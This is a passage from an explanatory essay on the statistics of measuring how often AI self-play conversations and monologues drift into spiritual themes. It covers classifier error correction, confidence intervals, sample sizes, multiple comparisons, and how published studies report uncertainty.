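Suppose that the judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it recognizes 90% of the conversations that really are spiritual, and a specificity of 97%, meaning it correctly rejects 97% of the rest. It labels 5% of conversations as spiritual. The true rate is then

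(observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.87

or about 2.3%. In 1,000 conversations, 23 would really be spiritual, and the judge would catch about 21 of them. It would also mislabel 3% of the other 977, which is about 29. More than half of the 50 conversations it flagged would be false alarms.

The correction is also uncertain. If people checked 100 ordinary transcripts and found three false alarms, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. If the rate is 1.0%, the corrected frequency is 4.5%. If it is 8.5%, false alarms alone would produce more than the observed 5%, and the best estimate is zero. For a rare theme, it's better to have people read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the rest, since a study of 200 has only ten flagged transcripts.

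If the scoring has the same error rates in both settings, errors of this kind can't explain the gap that Korpman found for Claude Opus 4.5, which showed spiritual behavior in 98% of monologues and 5% of conversations between two instances. The observed rate can't exceed the sensitivity or fall below the false-alarm rate, so the sensitivity must be roughly 98% or more and the false-alarm rate roughly 5% or less. Scoring that accurate can't make equal rates look so different. The error rates could differ between settings, though. For example, a judge that scores any solemn essay as spiritual would produce more false alarms on monologues.

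### Comparing two conditions

The way to test whether two rates differ is to calculate an interval for the difference. The common shortcut of checking whether their separate intervals overlap can miss real differences. If 30 of 200 conversations are spiritual in one set and 48 of 200 in another, the Wilson intervals are 11% to 21% and 19% to 30%, which overlap. But the difference is 9 points, with an interval of 1 to 17, so it is distinguishable from zero.

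Korpman reports spiritual behavior in 12.5% of monologues by Claude Opus 4.7 and 3.5% by Opus 4.8. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each model wrote 200 monologues, so that the counts were 25 and 7. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.125 × 0.875/200 + 0.035 × 0.965/200) = 0.027

and 1.96 times this is 5.2 points. The interval for the 9-point difference is therefore about 4 to 14 points. The rate probably did fall between the two releases, but the data fit a small drop almost as well as a large one. This interval also assumes 200 independent monologues, and it would be wider if they came from a handful of prompts.

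Using the same openings in both conditions usually makes the comparison more precise. If an opening about stillness raises both rates by ten points, subtracting one rate from the other removes that effect. Miller recommends analyzing the differences question by question for this reason. In self-play, the experimenter should match conversations by opening. Matching them by random seed helps little, because the choices in two conversations with the same seed soon become unrelated.

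### Choosing the number of runs

For a single rate near 50%, about 96 independent conversations give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 384 give a margin of 5. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations.

To compare two conditions, the experimenter first has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting. Miller's formula for matched questions can be adapted to openings:

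number of openings = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and K is the number of runs per opening in each condition. The σ² terms are the chance variation between runs of the same opening, and ω² is how much the true difference varies across openings. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

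Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a drop from 12.5% to 3.5%, so δ = 0.09. With made-up but plausible values of σ₁² = 0.10, σ₂² = 0.03 and ω² = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Runs per opening | Openings needed | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 136 |
| 5 | 35 | 175 |
| 20 | 16 | 320 |

One run per opening needs the fewest runs in total. More runs per opening make sense only when good openings are hard to write or when the openings themselves are under study. Even with unlimited runs, the experimenter would need about ten openings, because repeating a conversation reduces σ²/K but leaves ω² unchanged. (The formula is only approximate with so few.)

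Large differences can be detected with far fewer conversations. If the true rates are 98% and 5%, a study with five conversations per condition has about a 70% chance of finding the ending in all five conversations in the first condition and in none in the second. The Wilson intervals for those results are 57% to 100% and 0% to 43%. A small study is therefore a sensible first step when the expected effect is large, but it is close to useless for tracking gradual change between releases.

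### Many comparisons, and themes found by reading

A 95% interval excludes the true value about one time in twenty. If a researcher compares two identical models on 20 unrelated themes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the frequency of at least one theme will seem to differ between them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of comparisons. With 20 themes, a difference passes only if chance would produce one at least that large no more than 0.25% of the time. The hypothetical difference between 25 and 7 conversations out of 200 would pass, since chance would produce such a gap only once or twice in a thousand studies. A drop like the one Anthropic found in consciousness as the main topic, from 72% of conversations for Sonnet 4 to under 5% for later models, would remain significant after correction for any realistic number of comparisons.

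The results are more mixed for Ko and Geiping's debates, which compared how strongly the two models in each of 17 pairings pulled each other. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in 13 pairings, and 12 of those differences remain significant after correction for 17 comparisons. The exception is GPT-4o mini's lead over Gemini Flash, which has a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.43.

A Bonferroni correction requires knowing how many comparisons were made, which is impossible when someone reads the transcripts first and then names a theme. The reader has, in effect, compared every theme that might have stood out. Suppose there are 100 such themes, each with an independent 20% chance of appearing in any conversation. A particular theme has a 0.7% chance of appearing in at least four of five conversations, but there is a 49% chance that at least one of the 100 themes will. A reader would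 report that theme in "four out of five runs", even though it would appear in only one of the next five on average.

Researchers named most of the endings in this literature only after they had read the transcripts, including Anthropic's "spiritual bliss" and the "pure zen" of the MATS study. That is fine, since nobody could have listed the themes in advance, but the frequency has to be counted in conversations that weren't used to define the theme. With 200 transcripts, a researcher could read 50, write the definition, and then apply it unchanged to the other 150. If the theme appeared in 80% of the first group and 25% of the second, the researcher should report 25%.

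The risk is small for the main Opus 4 result, even though Anthropic picked the words for its table from the same 200 transcripts it was describing. A search through 200 unrelated conversations would not find "eternal" in 199 of them. The risk is much larger for five runs of one OLMo checkpoint.

### Which studies report their uncertainty

| Study | Size | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 200 conversations | None for self-play |
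| Anthropic, comparison of releases | 200 conversations per model | None with the percentages |
| Korpman, pairs and monologues | Not given in the summary | None in the summary |
| MATS researchers, many models | Usually five conversations per model or checkpoint | None, and few counts |
| Ko and Geiping, debates | 20 topics per pairing | 95% bootstrap intervals for the main pair measures |

Anthropic reports margins of error elsewhere in the same Opus 4 document. For example, in a test of harmful requests, the model responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time, plus or minus 0.30 percentage points. Miller also wrote the advice on error bars while employed at Anthropic. The self-play sections probably omit intervals because they were exploratory, but people have since used the numbers far beyond that purpose. Readers could easily mistake the range "90-100%" for a confidence interval, though Anthropic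 doesn't present it as one.

Readers can calculate some intervals themselves. Bliss endings occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations, and 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in circular talk. If the 200 conversations per model were independent, the Wilson intervals would be 26% to 39% and 48% to 62%. But Anthropic used different phrasings of one opening sentence and doesn't say how many phrasings there were. If there were ten, and conversations with the same phrasing had a correlation of 0.1, the second interval would widen to about 43% to 67%.

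Anthropic's automated audits found bliss at a rate of about 13%, which is harder to judge because the number of audits isn't public. If the auditor used each of its 207 standard instructions once, the interval would be 9% to 18%.

Ko and Geiping do considerably better. For each pairing they resampled whole topics, which is the right unit for a claim about debates in general. But for single models they resampled individual endpoints, so those intervals are probably too narrow. Claude Haiku's endpoints come from debates with only five partners, and endpoints with the same partner are likely to resemble one another. Haiku's partnerward pull is 0.27, with a published interval of 0.24 to 0.30. With 20 topics per partner and a correlation of 0.1 between endpoints with the same partner, the interval would be 1.7 times as wide, or about 0.21 to 0.32. Haiku would still be well below GPT-4.1 nano,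 which has a pull of 0.67. The basin separation scores have no intervals, so readers can't tell whether Grok's 1.55 is really higher than Nemotron's 1.50.
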